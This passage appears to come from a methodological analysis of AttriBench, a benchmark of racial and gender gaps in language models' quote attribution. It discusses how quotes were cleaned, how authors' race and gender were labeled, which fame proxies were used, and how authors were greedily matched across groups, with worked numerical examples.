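Claude recognized physicists in North America 4.2 times as often as physicists in Asia with similar records. The ratio for Wikipedia pages is 2.7. GPT-4o's ratio is 3.3 and Gemini's is 2.5, so Gemini did not amplify the gap in Wikipedia coverage. Some of the difference may come from names, because the prompt identified people by name alone and many Chinese and Korean researchers share the same name once it is written in the Latin alphabet. Adjusting for citations can't remove this effect, because citations don't measure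 how ambiguous a name is.

### What a new Wikipedia page adds

Liu and colleagues also asked whether Wikipedia itself makes models recognize people. Claude was 9.7 percentage points more likely to recognize physicists with a page, after adjustment, but people with pages differ from others in many ways. The researchers therefore took 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 (October 2023) and Claude 3.5 (April 2024) and compared them with similar physicists.

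The comparison used inverse probability weighting. For each physicist, the researchers estimate a probability p of getting a page, based on background factors. They then give more weight to physicists without a page who resemble those with one. The standard formula for the average effect on those who got a page is

effect = (1 / N₁) × [ Σ Yᵢ over those with a page − Σ Yᵢ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over those without ]

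N₁ is the number of physicists with a page, and Yᵢ is 1 if the model recognizes physicist i and 0 otherwise. The version printed in the paper sums only over physicists with a page, which leaves out the comparison group. The text describes reweighting that group, so the omission is probably a misprint.

Suppose that 10 prominent physicists each have a 50% chance of getting a page, and 100 others each have a 10% chance. Five prominent physicists and 10 others get one. The five prominent physicists without a page each receive a weight of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the 90 others a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. Together they count as 5 + 10 = 15 people, the same mix as the group with pages:

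| | With a page | Recognized | Without a page | Recognized | Recognized, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Others | 10 | 3 | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 95 | 12 | 4 |

An unweighted comparison gives 7/15 against 12/95, a difference of 34 points. The weighted comparison gives 7/15 against 4/15, a difference of 20 points. The other 14 points arose because prominent physicists were more likely to get pages.

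For the 53 real physicists, the estimated effect was 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 37), or about 14 more people recognized.

However, weighting balances only the factors used to estimate p. A physicist who wins a prize may get a Wikipedia page that month, along with news articles, interviews and a new university profile. Claude 3.5 could have learned about the physicist from any of these. Citations and career stage barely change in a few months, so they would not reflect this sudden rise in fame. It would be useful to check whether the older model, trained before the pages existed, already recognized these 53 physicists more often than their peers.

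Even taken at face value, the effect of having a Wikipedia page explains little of the gender gap. A second way to estimate an indirect effect is to multiply the group's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome, which VanderWeele calls the product method. Men were 0.62 percentage points more likely than women to have a Wikipedia page. If a page raised everyone's chance of recognition by 27 points, this difference would contribute 0.62 × 0.27, or about 0.17 points, to Claude's raw gap of 2.00. Using the 9.7-point estimate instead gives 0.06. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the rest of the training text, the checking procedure or the model's own treatment of women.

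## Collecting quotes and labeling their authors

A bias test needs quotes with known authors and a race and gender label for each author. Berman and colleagues took the quotes for AttriBench from JSTET, a collection of about 500,000 that another team published in 2018 for suggesting quotes to go with images. AttriBench is much smaller. Its intersectional dataset has 7,964 quotes, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Its multirace dataset has 7,656, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. Part of the reduction comes from matching authors on fame, but cleaning and labeling had already limited which authors could be matched.

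### Cleaning the collection

Berman and colleagues first removed entries that weren't credited to a single person by searching the author names for terms such as "and", "feat.", "Orchestra" and "University". Keyword filters are quick but can remove real people. "Press" was also on the list, so a loosely written filter would drop the geophysicist Frank Press. Where an entry combined a name with a role or a work, they kept only the name. They also merged spellings such as "C. S. Lewis" and "CS Lewis" and stored any name that followed "aka" as an alternative. When a quote ended with the author's name, they deleted the name because it would have given away the answer.

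They then kept only quotes of 5 to 30 words in Latin script. Very short quotes often have no single author. Čuljak, West and colleagues (2025) dropped quotes with fewer than five different words from *Quotegraph*, their network of people who mention each other in news quotes. They give the example of "I love you", which many people have said.

AttriBench includes at most ten quotes per author, so one prolific writer can't dominate a group. A tester who sets such a limit should choose each author's quotes at random, because popular quotes are easier to recall than ordinary ones.

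When JSTET listed the same quote under several authors, Berman and colleagues dropped every copy. The tester then doesn't have to decide who wrote the quote, but correct entries are lost too. If a woman's quote appears once under her name and once under a famous man's, both entries are removed. Widely repeated quotes are probably credited to extra authors most often, so the test may lose the quote of hers that a model would recall most easily. If the collection lists her quote only under the famous man's name, the wrong entry stays.

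### What other collections favor

A different source would supply different authors. *Quotebank* (Vaucher, Spitz and colleagues, 2021) extracted quotes from news articles. *QuoteKG* (Kuculo, Gottschalk and Demidova, 2022) used Wikiquote, a volunteer-edited website. *Quote Erat Demonstrandum* (Vuković, Arora and colleagues, 2022) classes Wikiquote among collections of mostly historical quotes.

| | Quotebank | QuoteKG |
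|---|---|---|
| Source | English news, 2008–2020 | Wikiquote in 55 languages |
| Quotes | 178 million | 880,878 |
| People quoted | 918,286 | 69,467 |
| Three most quoted | Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Mitt Romney | Friedrich Nietzsche, Oscar Wilde, Albert Einstein |
| Who identifies the author | A trained model | Volunteer editors |

Quotebank's ten most quoted people are nine politicians and Pope Francis, and Hillary Clinton is the only woman among them. Čuljak and colleagues built a network from Quotebank and found men in about 87% of its interactions. Americans made up 48.4% of the people in those interactions, and athletes were the largest occupational group, with people counted each time they appeared in all these figures. *Quootstrap* (2018), which describes an earlier extraction system, reports that 66% of the speakers in an older news collection were men. The two collections differ,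 but the figures suggest that news articles quote more men than women and quote individual men more often.

Quotebank would be a poor source for testing who gets credit for famous ideas. Its system attributed quotes only to people whom Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database, listed as alive when the news collection began, so it could not credit Roosevelt with anything. Many of the quotes are also likely to be passing remarks that no model would have memorized.

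The answers are also less reliable. Vaucher and colleagues' system was right for 86.9% of test passages. They examined its 155 errors and found that about a fifth came from unusable passages or mistakes in the human labels. The remaining errors still affect roughly one answer in ten, so a model that knew every speaker would score about ten percentage points too low. They hid the candidates' names during training, which kept the system from learning to favor the people journalists quote most.

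Wikiquote covers dead people much better, but its coverage depends on language. Kuculo and colleagues found 35 quotes by the footballer Michel Platini on the French site, two on the Italian site and no English page at all. The five most quoted people in QuoteKG are all men. Wikiquote's main advantage for a tester is that its editors put known misattributions in separate sections. QuoteKG marks 13,104 quotes, about 1.5% of the total, as misattributed or falsely claimed. A tester could use these to check the answers in a collection like JSTET.

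### When the answer key is wrong

People tend to misattribute sayings to famous names. Fred Shapiro's *Anonymous was a woman* describes many women whose lines are now credited to better-known men. Shapiro edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, which traces quotes to their earliest known sources.

The Yale Alumni Magazine article discusses the line "I will defend to the death your right to say it", which most people credit to Voltaire. Evelyn Beatrice Hall, who used the pen name S. G. Tallentyre, wrote it in her 1906 book *The Friends of Voltaire* to sum up his attitude in her own words. *Bartlett's*, another well-known book of quotations, listed the line as a paraphrase of a 1770 letter by Voltaire, but it is not in that letter or anywhere else in his works. Bessie Stanley of Lincoln, Kansas, won $250 in a 1905 magazine contest with a passage about success that often appears under Ralph Waldo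 Emerson's name.

Shapiro set out to find women's quotes, so his list can't show how often men lose credit in the same way. Misattribution doesn't always favor White men. Marianne Williamson's "Our deepest fear is not that we are inadequate" often circulates as part of a speech by Nelson Mandela. Kuculo and colleagues mention a popular definition of insanity that people credit to Albert Einstein, Benjamin Franklin or Mark Twain, none of whom said it.

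These errors can reverse the scoring. If the answer key credits Voltaire, a model gets no point for correctly naming Hall but gets one for repeating the mistake. Suppose a model recalls 25% of the quotes that a group really wrote, but repeats popular misattributions 80% of the time. The group's score rises by about half a percentage point if 1% of its quotes are misattributed, and by almost three points if 5% are.

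Berman and colleagues checked 100 quotes from each dataset by hand and found two wrong attributions among the 200. With a random sample of that size, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%. This is good evidence against widespread errors, but much weaker evidence about any one group. An even split would give each group about 25 checked quotes per dataset. If 10% of a group's attributions were wrong, a check of 25 quotes would find no errors about 7% of the time.

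The result also depends on which sources the checkers used. Anyone who relied on that *Bartlett's* entry would have approved Voltaire as the author. The *New Yale Book of Quotations* would be a better reference, since Shapiro writes in *Quotations by Women* that restoring such lines to little-known women is one of the Yale book's most notable features. A check of the finished dataset cannot find women's quotes that the collection listed only under someone else's name or that the rule about duplicates removed.

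### Labeling race and gender

To label the authors, Berman and colleagues first searched Wikidata for each name. They looked at up to three entries, because the top one sometimes didn't list race or gender. Checking several entries finds more labels, but a later entry may describe a different person with the same name.

If Wikidata had no label for an author, the researchers asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's sonar, multiple-choice questions about the author's race and gender. The questions gave only the author's name. An author stayed in the dataset only if both models chose the same answer and neither chose "Other".

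Wikidata supplied most of the gender labels in the intersectional dataset but few of the race labels:

| Group | Race from Wikidata | Gender from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 27.9% | 69.8% |
| Black men | 18.2% | 74.7% |
| White women | 2.2% | 76.3% |
| White men | 5.4% | 80.2% |

Across all four groups, the models supplied about 87% of the race labels, partly because Wikidata has strict rules for recording ethnicity. CityGraph's *ethnic group (P172)*, a copy of Wikidata's description of the ethnicity field, requires a "VERY high standard of proof", such as the person's own statement or wide agreement among scholars. Editors probably also record ethnicity less often for White people because many sources omit it as not worth mentioning.

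Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

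Suppose each labeling model mislabels 10% of authors. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the six wrong race options, both models give the same wrong label to 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/6, or 0.17%, of authors. If each model mislabels half the authors that the other mislabels, and they choose the same wrong label for 60% of those shared errors, that share rises to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%. Sonar can search the web, which may make its errors less like GPT-4o-mini's.

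Berman and colleagues also checked the labels of 200 authors by hand, 25 from each group in each dataset, and found that two had the wrong race or gender label. Errors at this rate would hardly affect the results. If 1% of the authors in each of two groups really belonged to the other, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9.8.

The labels for JSTET as a whole are less certain. The figure of 82% White authors in the original collection relies on GPT-4o-mini's labels alone, so it may be too high if the model tends to answer "White" for authors it can't identify.

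### Who the labeling leaves out

More seriously, requiring two models to agree on a label can change which authors remain, even if every remaining label is correct. The models will usually give the same label to an author they both recognize. They may also do so for an unfamiliar author whose name suggests a particular group, but an unfamiliar author whose name gives less indication of group is more likely to be dropped.

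Suppose 100 Black authors and 100 White authors are equally famous and have no race label on Wikidata. Both labeling models know 40 authors in each group and guess the rest from their names. Because they usually guess "White" for a common English name, they agree on the right label for 50 of the unknown White authors but only 10 of the unknown Black authors. They disagree about the others. The model under test recalls 30% of quotes by the known authors and 5% of quotes by the unknown ones:

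| | Black authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|
| Known, kept | 40 | 40 |
| Unknown, kept | 10 | 50 |
| Unknown, dropped | 50 | 10 |
| Score before dropping anyone | 15% | 15% |
| Score among authors kept | 25% | 16% |

The model treats both groups alike, but the labeling creates a nine-point advantage for Black authors. Checking the labels by hand would find no errors, and matching on fame would not help because all the authors are equally famous. In AttriBench, this kind of selection would hide an advantage for White authors rather than create one. Taking some labels from Wikidata avoids the need for agreement, but Black authors with a well-documented ethnicity are probably better known to models too.

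The effect may differ for other groups. Two models can agree that an author named Nguyen is Asian without knowing anything about her, so more unknown Asian authors would stay in the dataset. Asian authors could then seem harder to recall than equally famous Black authors. But names don't identify every group equally well. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* tested a commercial tool that guesses people's origins from their names. The tool identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names correctly, did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian names, and failed completely on some others, mainly Latin American ones.

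Research on gender labels shows the same trade-off between mislabeling people and leaving them out. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three tools on 11,999 marathon runners who had reported their own gender. The best tool, NamSor, mislabeled 4.8% of them. Its most confident labels had an error rate of 1.1%, but keeping only those left about a fifth of the runners unlabeled. Without a confidence cutoff, NamSor mislabeled 12.8% of runners from Asia and 0.4% of those from Europe, so the runners left unlabeled by the cutoff were probably disproportionately Asian. Language models may label authors more accurately when their training data covers them, but a tester should still hand-label a sample of the dropped authors and run the bias test on their quotes.

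### Four races and two genders

The labeling question offered Middle Eastern and Indigenous as answers, but Berman and colleagues left both groups out because each had too few authors. Assigned labels can be especially inaccurate for small groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which US datasets misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

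The four remaining categories are broad. "Asian" puts Japanese and Pakistani authors together, although models may have seen very different amounts of text about them. "Latino" can't be combined with "Black" or "White", so an Afro-Cuban poet has to go in one group or be dropped when the models' labels differ. The dataset has no nonbinary authors.

Asking people how they identify would be better, but *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* notes that this isn't feasible in large studies of historical data. AttriBench therefore labels many authors according to how two language models classify them, which may differ from how the authors described themselves.

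## Measuring fame and quote volume

A tester needs more than one measure of exposure because a quote can be much more common than its author's name. Many pages contain Evelyn Beatrice Hall's line about defending to the death your right to speak, which most people credit to Voltaire. Pages that mention Hall are much rarer, and pages with both her name and the line must be rarer still.

Mentions of an author mainly help a model guess, repetitions of a quote help it memorize the wording, and co-occurrence helps it connect that wording to a name. The number of different quotes by an author measures how many of the author's lines somebody collected, which doesn't correspond to any one of these routes. Two authors with 50 quotes each can differ enormously in how often people repeat those quotes.

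Counting copies of exact wording works fairly well for older texts. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) blanked out a character's name in short passages from 571 works of fiction and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to supply it. They also searched Google and the Pile, an open collection of training text, for ten-word strings from each book and averaged the number of results. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between GPT-4's accuracy and the average number of results was 0.74 for Google and 0.84 for the Pile, where 1 means that both measures put the books in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For later books, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.21, partly because fewer copies of copyrighted books are online. Modern quotes circulate more freely than modern novels, so phrase counts may work better for them.

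For fame, a tester can choose among several proxies:

| Proxy | What it counts | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search hits | Google's estimate of the pages that match a name | Less than a cent per name | Unstable estimates, shared names |
| Exact counts in Dolma | Every occurrence of a name in an open training corpus | A public search service, or days of computing for a new index | Shared names, missed spellings |
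| Wikipedia page views | Visits to a person's article | Free | No score for people without an article |
| Citations | Scholarly works that cite a person | Free in databases such as OpenAlex | Little information about non-scholars |

### Search hits

Berman and colleagues got the search hits for each author's name through DataForSEO, a company that sells search data. DataForSEO's *Can I get the total number of results from Google?* gives a 2021 example of a search that cost $0.006. At that price, hits for all 16,570 authors in the unmatched four-race sample would cost about $100. In the same example, Google reported 336 million results for "chicken curry", but the reply contained only 103 items, so nobody can check the number.

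Google doesn't recommend using its hit counts to measure fame. Its search liaison, Danny Sullivan, called them "really broad estimates" and said they don't necessarily measure popularity, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024). Language Log's *Climategate, Tiger, and Google hit counts* advises researchers never to take an estimate above a few hundred at face value, and the average AttriBench author has more than 100,000 hits.

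Linguists have complained about search engine hit counts for two decades. In *Googleology is Bad Science* (2007), Adam Kilgarriff reported that when 30 searches were repeated a day later, the count changed by more than 10% in nine cases and by a factor of two in six. He explained that search engines send queries to different computers, which may hold different versions of the index. He also found that Google's interface for automated queries gave much lower counts than its website, often one-eighteenth as large. A tester should therefore collect every count in the same way and at about the same time.

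On the base-10 logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of two equals 0.30, more than half the difference between White men and Black women in the unmatched collection. That is serious for one author, but random errors mostly cancel in a group average. Each group in AttriBench's intersectional dataset has 742 authors. If a fifth of their counts were wrong by a factor of two, half too high and half too low, the group's average would typically be off by about 0.005.

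Noisy counts can also rank things well when the true values cover a wide range. *Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams* (Keller and Lapata, 2003) found that search counts for word pairs correlated highly with counts in an ordinary text corpus. If authors' hits range from a thousand to ten million, an error of a factor of two rarely makes an obscure author look famous.

Collecting the counts has become harder since AttriBench's release in April 2026. Beus (2026), in *Why Google ranking data collection is changing*, reports that since September Google has answered some queries with results very different from its regular ones. *Google Plays Dumb*, by the search-data company Nozzle, found that Google often gave automated trackers results for only one word of the query, such as pages about the TV series *Easy* for "easy strawberry jam". This affected up to two-fifths of result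 pages a day in September. It is unclear whether the reported counts change too, but a tester who searches for Alice Walker and gets pages about other Alices shouldn't trust the count.

### Shared names

Shared names always push a count upward, so the errors they cause don't cancel out as random errors do. Berman and colleagues consider this problem relatively rare in their data because all their authors are notable public figures, but notable people also share names with each other. A search for the composer John Adams also finds pages about the second US president. Suppose that 100,000 pages mention only the composer and 9.9 million mention only the president. The composer's fame score is then log₁₀(10,000,000) = 7 instead of 5, which makes him look 100 times as famous as he is.

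Exact counts in a corpus can also include mentions of other people. A search for "Martin Luther", for example, counts every mention of Martin Luther King. Romanized Chinese and Korean names overlap, which may inflate the counts for those authors even more. Matching would then pair them with authors who are more famous than they are.

Searching for more versions of a name finds mentions that one spelling misses, but it can add more errors than it removes. *LMEnt* compared ways of finding Wikipedia passages about a particular person or thing. In long lists of results, 84% of passages were relevant when the search used only the exact main name, compared with 27% when it included aliases and ignored capitalization. For example, one alias for Buffalo, New York, was "City of Light", which is better known as a nickname for Paris.

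Labeling each mention with the person it refers to kept the figure over 97%. Labeling English Wikipedia, which has about 3.6 billion tokens, took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. Dolma is about 700 times larger, so it would take roughly ten years on the same hardware. A remedy that needs less computation is to read a random sample of the passages that contain a name, then multiply the name's total count by the share of the sample that refers to the right person.

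### Exact counts in training text

Dolma is an open collection of text for training language models. Berman and colleagues searched a version with about 2.6 trillion tokens using Infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a search engine that counts phrases with a suffix array. The array lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there.

For "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

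1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All the entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. To count "to be", the program finds the first and last such entries, numbers 5 and 6, which show that the phrase occurs twice, without reading the whole text. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Building the index for that corpus took about two days on one large computer and 10 terabytes of disk space.

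Infini-gram's developers run a public service that already includes Dolma, so most testers don't need to build their own index. But indexing a newer corpus can be expensive. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used 16 computers for a week and about 100 terabytes of storage to index 7.4 trillion tokens for *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*.

Name counts in Dolma are repeatable, unlike Google's, and they include every occurrence of a name, while Google counts each page only once. But even an exact count in Dolma only estimates a model's exposure to a name if the model trained on different text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so a tester can't tell how closely Dolma resembles it.

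### Page views and citations

Wikipedia page views largely avoid the problem of shared names, because each John Adams has his own article. However, they measure readers' interest rather than how often an author appears in the text a model learns from.

Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with mentions in the training text. They took 5,000 random people from Wikidata and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. Across all 400, page views and mentions had a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.56 among the 200 most mentioned people and 0.003 among the 200 least mentioned. The overall figure is high partly because the sample contains only the extremes. Almost any measure can separate very famous people from nearly unknown ones, but matching requires finer distinctions.

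Results from other comparisons vary widely. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.81 between a popularity score and counts in the Pile for 525 concepts. The studies differ in their texts and subjects, so a tester should check page views against mentions for the authors in the test.

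A tester could also ask how familiar a name is to the model itself. Abdallah and colleagues calculated the average log-probability of the tokens in a name when the model sees no other text:

familiarity = (1 / L) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens in the name)

Here L is the number of tokens. Across 22 models, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views. It needs no training text, but it would be a poor choice for matching. If a model has learned less about women than about men with the same exposure, matching on the model's familiarity could hide the difference the test is meant to find.

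Citation counts are most useful when every author in the test is a researcher. They are a poor measure of fame for the novelists, athletes and politicians on a quote website. Even for Albert Einstein, they measure how often scholars cite his physics, which has little to do with how often people repeat his remarks about life.

### Checking search hits against Dolma

To check their search hits, Berman and colleagues counted how often each author's exact name appears in Dolma. The logarithms of the two counts had a correlation of 0.85 in the intersectional dataset and 0.77 in the multirace dataset. Within individual groups, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.87 in the first dataset and 0.69 to 0.85 in the second. Most authors also fell in or near the same tenth of the fame ranking with either count.

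The agreement between search hits and Dolma counts makes it unlikely that the fame ranking results mostly from errors in Google's estimates. The agreement is weaker in the multirace dataset, where search hits account for about 59% of the variation in Dolma counts (0.77²), compared with 72% in the intersectional dataset.

Correlations can't reveal every kind of error. Both counts come from searches for the same string, so both can inflate the fame of John Adams the composer without weakening the correlation. The correlation within a group also stays the same when a difference affects all its members equally. If Dolma contained half as many mentions of every Asian author, each of their logarithmic scores would fall by 0.30, but the correlation among Asian authors would not change. Berman and colleagues drew a separate trend line for each group and noted that the slopes were similar, but the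 heights of the lines matter too. The most direct check is to compare the groups' average Dolma counts after matching.

### Checking names beside quotes

Berman and colleagues also measured co-occurrence for 3,188 quotes from the intersectional dataset, 797 per group, by searching Google for the author's name and the full quote, both in quotation marks. They added 1 to each count before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined:

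| Group | Mean log₁₀(count + 1) | Median count |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.670 | 36 |
| White men | 1.659 | 33 |
| Black men | 1.656 | 34 |
| White women | 1.569 | 30 |

(The median counts come from converting the reported logarithms back.)

Differences in the number of pages that pair authors' names with their quotes probably don't explain why accuracy is highest for White men. Their counts are not clearly higher than other groups', and Black women have the highest mean count but the lowest accuracy. White women's counts are lower than White men's by 0.09 on the logarithmic scale. This difference would produce an accuracy gap of less than one point at the slope estimated earlier for a model that scores 25%, which was nine points per tenfold increase in count. But GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named White men correctly about ten points more often than any other group.

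Groups with similar average scores can still differ in their most repeated quotes. In a hypothetical example, every quote in group A has a logarithmic score of 2. In group B, a quarter of the quotes score 1, half score 2 and a quarter score 3. Both groups have a mean and median of 2. If a model recalls only quotes that score above 2.5, it recalls none of group A's quotes and 25% of group B's. Comparing the full distributions would reveal group B's high-scoring quotes.

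The search also counts pages that don't credit the author. On a page of 100 quotes, it pairs every name with every quote. If a page credits Nelson Mandela with Marianne Williamson's line but mentions her anywhere, the search counts it toward her total. The search also misses abridged quotes and doesn't measure how many other pages give the wrong name.

Google's counts for exact phrases can also be very inaccurate. Davis (2015), in *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*, searched for "it is you who are mad". Google reported about 2,840,000 results but returned only 40. Eighteen days later, it reported 119,000 and returned 28. Davis notes that the reported counts could be closer to the truth, but the two still differ by a factor of 24.

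Dolma could provide a second check. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the public service can count how often two phrases occur within 100 tokens of each other, a limit that users can raise to 1,000. For common phrases, it examines a sample of 50,000 documents by default. If a name appears in a million documents and the quote is nearby in 40 of them, this 5% sample has about a 13% chance of missing all 40 (0.95⁴⁰). A safer method is to retrieve the documents that contain the quote, which are usually far fewer, and search them for names. This would also show who else is credited with the quote.

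Berman and colleagues gave several reasons for not matching on co-occurrence. Besides the role of guessing, they noted that exact searches miss shortened and paraphrased quotes. They also worried that matching would remove part of the disparity they wanted to measure. If websites credit Black authors less often than equally famous White authors, the measured gap would exclude the effect of that difference.

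That last reason is sound in principle, but it matters less in the intersectional dataset. Co-occurrence was nearly equal there, so matching on it would probably have changed the average gaps very little. Berman and colleagues do not report checking this for the multirace dataset, so co-occurrence could explain more of the gaps for Asian and Latino authors.

### Ten quotes or four hundred

Berman and colleagues limited AttriBench to ten quotes per author before matching, which discarded information about quote volume. An author with 400 quotes in the source collection therefore looks the same as one with ten.

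Matching on fame doesn't fully correct for this. A former head of state and an aphorist may have equal search hits, but people mention the aphorist mostly to quote her. If one group contains more authors like her, its quotes may be easier to recall at the same level of fame. A tester can keep the limit for scoring but also record each author's original number of quotes, then check whether the matched groups differ in that number.

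## Matching authors across groups

Once every author has a fame score and a quote count, the tester has to choose authors so that the groups are similar on both. Berman and colleagues used greedy matching, which takes one author at a time, matches that author with one from every other group, and never revises an earlier choice. Field and colleagues also used greedy matching for their Wikipedia biographies.

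### The algorithm

AttriBench uses only authors with at least 1,000 search hits, which is a fame score of 3 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. The reference group is the smallest group, which is Black women in the intersectional dataset and Latino authors in the multirace dataset. Each reference author needs one partner from each of the M = 3 other groups.

The algorithm sorts authors into bins by their number of quotes, using the base-2 logarithm rounded down:

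b = ⌊log₂(quote count)⌋

Because no author has more than ten quotes, there are four bins. Bin 0 holds authors with one quote, bin 1 those with two or three, bin 2 those with four to seven, and bin 3 those with eight to ten.

One run works as follows:

1. Put the reference authors in random order. Sort each other group from least to most famous, and give each group j an offset Δⱼ of zero.
2. Take the next reference author, with fame hᵣ and bin bᵣ.
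3. In each other group, find where the target fame hᵣ − Δⱼ falls in the sorted list. Move up from there to the first unused author in bin bᵣ. If there is none, search again in bin bᵣ − 1, and so on down to bin 0.
4. Add up the squared differences in fame, E = Σ (hⱼ − hᵣ)², where hⱼ is the fame of the partner from group j. Accept the match if E < λM. Berman and colleagues set λ to 1, so E must be below 3.
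5. After accepting a match, mark the partners as used and add hⱼ − hᵣ to each Δⱼ. Find the smallest quote count among the four authors and sample that many quotes from each of them.
6. Return to step 2 until no reference authors are left.

In Berman and colleagues' pseudocode for step 3, the algorithm tries lower bins only if the search finds nobody, but in their text it tries them when a match fails the test in step 4. The two versions could keep different authors, so anyone reproducing the dataset should check the published code.

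The random order makes every run different. Berman and colleagues did 100 runs and ranked them on five criteria: more authors per group, more quotes per group, higher average fame, a smaller difference between the highest and lowest group averages, and a smaller typical difference within matches. They added the five ranks and kept the run with the lowest total. None of the criteria depends on a model's answers, so the choice follows Stuart's rule that matches should be selected without using the outcomes.

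### Two matches by hand

In an invented run, the first Black woman has a fame of 5.00 and three quotes, and the second has a fame of 4.60 and nine quotes. The algorithm finds these partners:

| Match | Group | Target fame | Partner's fame | Difference from reference | New offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Black men | 5.00 | 5.02 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| First | White women | 5.00 | 5.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
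| First | White men | 5.00 | 5.30 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second | Black men | 4.58 | 4.61 | +0.01 | 0.03 |
| Second | White women | 4.50 | 4.52 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second | White men | 4.30 | 4.35 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

E is 0.10 for the first match and 0.07 for the second, so the algorithm accepts both. Because the first White man has twice as many search hits as the first Black woman, the algorithm lowers its next target for White men by 0.30 and chooses a man with 44% fewer hits than the second Black woman. Neither White man is a close match, but the two White men average 4.825 and the two Black women average 4.80.

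The offset Δⱼ is the sum of all the differences so far, so after n matches, a group's average fame differs from the reference average by exactly Δⱼ / n. The offset stays small because the search only moves up from the target. After each match, it equals the amount by which the newest partner's fame exceeds the target. In the second match, for example, the White man's fame is 4.35 and the target is 4.30, so the offset is 0.05.

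This keeps the group averages nearly equal by following one mismatch with another in the opposite direction. Nearly equal averages are therefore weak evidence that the matched authors are alike.

The offset also balances fame per author, not per quote. Suppose the smallest quote count is two in the first match and eight in the second. Averaged over quotes, the White men's fame is (2 × 5.30 + 8 × 4.35) / 10 = 4.54, and the Black women's is 4.68. Over hundreds of matches, such differences should mostly cancel. If they are unrelated to the number of quotes, I expect about 0.01 or 0.02 to remain, which is too little to matter much. A tester who scores models per quote can easily check how much remains.

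### Whom the result describes

The chosen run has 742 authors and 1,991 quotes per group in the intersectional dataset, and 831 authors and 1,914 quotes per group in the multirace dataset. Each author contributes fewer than three quotes on average, partly because each match uses the smallest quote count among its four authors.

The algorithm keeps most of the reference group and a small part of the largest group:

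| Dataset | Group | Authors before matching | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersectional | Black women | 847 | 88% |
| Intersectional | Black men | 1,461 | 51% |
| Intersectional | White women | 3,945 | 19% |
| Intersectional | White men | 6,098 | 12% |
| Multirace | Latino | 938 | 89% |
| Multirace | Black | 2,308 | 36% |
| Multirace | Asian | 3,281 | 25% |
| Multirace | White | 10,043 | 8% |

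Black women average 4.77 before matching and 5.03 after it. For the average to rise that much, the 105 women the algorithm dropped must have averaged about 2.9, or roughly 800 hits. The minimum of 1,000 hits therefore probably excluded most of them. White men's average falls from 5.26 to 5.03, so the matched White men have about 40% fewer hits than White men in the whole collection.

The intersectional dataset therefore shows how models treat authors who are about as famous as the quoted Black women with at least 1,000 hits. Stuart distinguishes a treatment's average effect on the people who received it from its average effect on everyone. The dataset's results are analogous to the first, with Black women in place of the treated group.

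The choice of reference group matters if the gap changes with fame. Suppose the gap between White men and Black women has these values:

| Fame | Gap (points) | Share of Black women | Share of White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Middle | 6 | 35% | 35% |
| High | 15 | 15% | 40% |

The average gap is 5.4 points at Black women's levels of fame and 8.6 points at White men's. Both are correct, but AttriBench's design estimates the first.

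Medical researchers have used a similar design to compare three treatments. *Matching Estimators for Causal Effects of Multiple Treatments* (Scotina, Beaudoin and Gutman, 2018) calls it common referent matching and warns that its results apply only to a subset of the population. According to *Matching Algorithms for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments* (Scotina and Gutman, 2018), effects estimated for different reference groups generally can't be combined. In AttriBench's multirace dataset, the gap between Black and White authors applies at Latino authors' levels of fame. The intersectional dataset uses Black women's levels, so a tester shouldn't subtract a gap in one dataset from a gap in the other.

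Scotina and Gutman also defend narrow comparisons, arguing that a credible answer about some people can be more useful than a doubtful one about everyone. This is a good argument for AttriBench's choice, because if hardly any Black women in the collection are as famous as its most famous White men, no matching method can estimate the gap well at that level of fame.

Discarding most of the White men also has a limited effect on precision, because the uncertainty in a gap depends on both groups and there are fewer Black women. If authors' scores vary equally in both groups, using all 6,098 White men instead of 742 would narrow the gap's confidence interval by at most about 25%, and it would require about eight times as many queries for White men.

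### Why equal averages are not enough

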